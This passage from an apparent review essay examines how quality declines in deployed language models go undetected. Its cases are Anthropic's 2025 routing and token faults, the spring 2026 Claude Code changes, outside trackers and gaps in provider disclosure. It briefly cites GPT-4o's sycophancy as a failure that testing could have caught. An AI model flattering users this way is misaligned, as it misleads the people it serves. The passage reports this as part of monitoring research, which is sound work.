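The longest-running problem was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs and got worse answers. The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, which is the figure Chishti and colleagues cite. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got a series of bad answers while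 others saw nothing unusual.

A fault like this is hard to find by testing average quality. Suppose the wrong servers lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points (Anthropic gives no figure). With 0.8% of requests affected, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.16 points. If 6% of answers flip between right and wrong, a paired test would need about 180,000 questions to detect that drop with 80% power. With 16% of requests affected, accuracy would fall by 3.2 points and the test would need about 450 questions. Change detectors that send few requests would also have been unlikely to find the fault quickly. At the initial rate, a monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days.

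The stray characters began on 25 August, after Anthropic misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Software can detect a Thai word in an English answer without a language model, and Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

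Claude sometimes dropped the likeliest token from consideration. Its calculations run across many chips, and some steps used more precise numbers than others, so the steps could produce different results for which token was likeliest. Anthropic had found a version of this problem in December 2024 and worked around it. In August 2025 its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the likeliest tokens. Whether this fault appeared depended on the number of requests in a batch, and even on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed it in Claude Haiku 3.5 and later saw complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4.

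Anthropic says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that wrote a wrong word and then corrected itself would get full marks on a test that grades only the final answer. The company also admits it relied too much on noisy tests. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, so the engineers had few examples to study.

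Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened its investigation late that month. Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Some may have been unrelated to the routing error, which affected less than 1% of Sonnet 4 requests when the complaints began. Users also raise false alarms, though nobody knows how often.

Afterwards, Anthropic developed tests that more reliably distinguish working versions of its software from broken ones. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers, because a test on a separate machine can't detect a routing error.

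A provider's notices can be imprecise about when an incident ended. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, said that the company had dealt with each cause and saw no ongoing issues. According to the postmortem, the rollout of the routing fix finished on 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and on 18 September on Amazon's. Anyone checking a monitor's alarms against status pages should therefore allow for errors of several days.

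### Claude Code in spring 2026

The next incident affected Claude Code but not the API, which other companies' software uses to reach the same models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes three changes to the coding product's instructions, settings and software. Because the changes were confined to that product, a monitor that queried Claude directly would have found nothing wrong.

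On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long periods of thinking had made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown that this would make Claude slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. The tests therefore predicted the decline, but Anthropic misjudged what users would prefer. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

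The 26 March change contained a bug. When someone returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, to save money. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn as well. Claude kept working but increasingly lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repeated itself.

The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several layers of automated tests. The bug occurred only after an hour's pause in a session, so tests that start a new session for each task could not have triggered it. Anthropic's staff also missed it, partly because an unrelated display change hid it in most sessions. Confirming the cause took more than a week. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits sooner, because the software could no longer reuse stored work. Tracking how quickly users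 reached those limits might have given an earlier warning than testing answer quality.

On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to keep text between actions to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. But while investigating users' complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt to measure their effects. On one test, the new instruction caused a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

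This is the clearest case in these reports of an automated test catching a decline in a live product. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's internal tests failed to catch any of the three issues. That is a little too harsh, since the company knew in advance about the effect of less reasoning and its tests found this one within four days. But complaints had prompted the investigation, and Anthropic doesn't say how large the test was or how many other tests showed no drop. The drop could be due to chance, although finding it in two models makes that less likely.

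Anthropic also checked whether a language model could have found the reasoning bug by reviewing the code. Given the faulty change and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. This kind of review looks for the cause of a decline before launch, so it could help with faults that ordinary tests don't trigger. But the check covered a single bug that Anthropic already knew about, and the company gives no false-alarm rate. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug appeared, so customers couldn't have used that model to catch it at the time.

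Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of tests on each model whenever it changes the system prompt, and to introduce risky changes gradually.

### Alarms from outside

Marginlab, an outside tracker that runs Claude Code on 50 software tasks a day, may have detected another Claude Code fault in January 2026. When people discussed its results on the forum Hacker News, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, replied that a fault had appeared on 26 January and that the team had rolled it back on 28 January, as soon as they found it. He didn't say how they found it, so we can't tell whether Marginlab detected it first.

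Fifty tasks a day is also too few to detect most declines quickly. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the smallest change in pass rate that would be statistically significant. The tracker would detect a real decline of that size only about half the time, so the last column shows the larger decline that the tracker would detect 80% of the time.

| Tasks | Time needed | Change needed for significance (points) | Decline detected 80% of the time (points) |
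|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 day | 13.8 | 20 |
| 350 | 1 week | 4.8 | 7 |
| 1,400 | 4 weeks | 2.3 | 3.3 |

By the same calculation, a two-day fault like the one in January would have to lower the pass rate by about 14 points for the tracker to detect it reliably. A three-point fall, roughly the size of the one that led Anthropic to withdraw the limit on reply length, would take more than four weeks to detect. In the same discussion, a co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of software tasks, advised running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. That would require 30 to 60 times as many runs, which few outsiders could afford.

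During the spring incident, Stella Laurenzo, who works on AI at the chip maker AMD, instead analysed logs of ordinary use. According to InfoQ, she examined 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which the agent uses to read and edit files and run programs. She found that Claude had started editing code straight away rather than researching it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ says these symptoms closely match Anthropic's later account, though that account doesn't confirm every claim.

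The analysis needed no extra model queries and gave the complaints a measurable basis. Because it drew on her normal use of the product, it could also detect faults in the software as well as in the model. But the mix of tasks in one person's logs can change over time, and that alone could alter the balance between reading and editing. Anthropic also disputed part of the interpretation. Another member of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied that a change in February had hidden the model's thinking from the screen without reducing it. Measures based on visible reasoning are therefore less convincing than the shift in tool calls, because a display change shouldn't affect tool calls.

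The best-confirmed alarm from an outside monitor is the one that Leshin and colleagues raised at Parasail. But neither that alarm nor the suspected changes that log-probability tracking found showed that the models' answers had got worse.

### What providers disclose

Outsiders can rarely confirm an alarm because providers publish too little about what they are running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine model developers and seven hosting companies on whether they disclose changes after release. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but is not publicly disclosed.

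| What the developer does | Developers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers dated or numbered model names | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents names that stay fixed to one version | 5 |
| Publishes which version each general name now refers to | 2 |
| Lets outsiders match a reply to the safety evaluation of that version | 0 |

A safety report may therefore describe a different system from the one customers use, and customers have no way to check. For instance, DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions since May 2024. It recorded at least one of these upgrades in its public list of changes, but someone who looked only at the name would have missed it.

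Choosing a dated version helps with changes to the model itself, but it wouldn't have helped Claude Code's users in spring 2026, because the faults were in the product around the model. Independent testing can also run into legal obstacles, since six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or may discourage it by limiting competitive use.

OpenAI had the highest total, 23 out of 37, and Meta the lowest, with 8. Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks met two. Fireworks also had the highest rate of suspected changes in the log-probability study, while OpenAI had none. Two companies are far too few to show that hosts with poor disclosure change their models more often, and Abraham and Bucknall measured disclosure, not the number of silent updates. One person did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

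### Why incidents can't give a detection rate

A detection rate is the share of all real declines that monitors catch. Published incidents can't provide this because they leave out declines that nobody noticed as well as those that monitors caught and developers fixed quietly. This invented example shows two companies, each with 100 declines in a year:

| | Company with good monitors | Company with poor monitors |
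|---|---|---|
| Monitors catch it and the company fixes it quietly | 80 | 5 |
| Users notice it and the company publishes a report | 5 | 5 |
| Nobody notices | 15 | 90 |
| True detection rate | 80% | 5% |

Each company publishes five reports, all about declines that users noticed first. One company's monitors catch 16 times as many declines as the other's, but a reader of the reports would conclude that neither company's monitors ever work.

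The public may not learn about a fault that a company catches and fixes. Anthropic found a token fault in December 2024 and worked around it, but described it publicly only after removing the workaround had led to a worse problem. If the workaround had stayed in place, outsiders might never have heard about the original fault. Anthropic doesn't say whether a monitor or a person found it.

*Evaluation Blindness*, a review of many incidents, has the same gap. It sorts failures into six classes: model drift, infrastructure, integration with other software, evaluation, safety and compliance, and operations. It counts 53% of 36 verifiable public incidents as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual check. This figure doesn't measure how often monitors miss declines, because the incidents it discusses include some that don't involve a model getting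 worse over time. Examples are a lawyer's brief with invented cases, an airline chatbot that made up a refund policy, and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, which isn't a language model. The abstract also describes a set of 50 incidents as real, but according to the text some are synthetic.

More usefully, the paper distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a team could have detected with a test it wasn't running. GPT-4o's sycophancy was the second kind, as was the Claude routing error once it had grown. The paper also cites a study in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of the outputs fell by a factor of 6.5, a decline that a monitor measuring only accuracy would have missed.

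People who monitor AI systems for a living have similar complaints about the record. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collected views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology from three workshops with more than 200 participants and from 87 papers. Participants said that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage, that companies have little incentive to report their own incidents, and that much relevant information is proprietary. One warned that pop-up surveys tend to get answers only from unhappy users, which is a problem for any monitor that relies on feedback.

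NIST's *New Report*, a web page that summarises the findings, lists detecting degradation and drift among the barriers to monitoring. The full document adds a shortage of reliable answer keys, the cost of tracking performance over long periods, and the need for agreed baselines and thresholds for action. These are opinions rather than measurements of how well monitors work. They come from workshops held in April and May 2025 and a literature review that stopped that June, so they predate both Anthropic incidents and most of the detection methods published since.

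A developer could measure what share of faults its monitors catch by putting known faults back into a test copy of its system. It would also need null tests, with no fault present, to count false alarms. Anthropic's review of old code with Opus 4.7 was a small step in this direction, with one fault and no null test.
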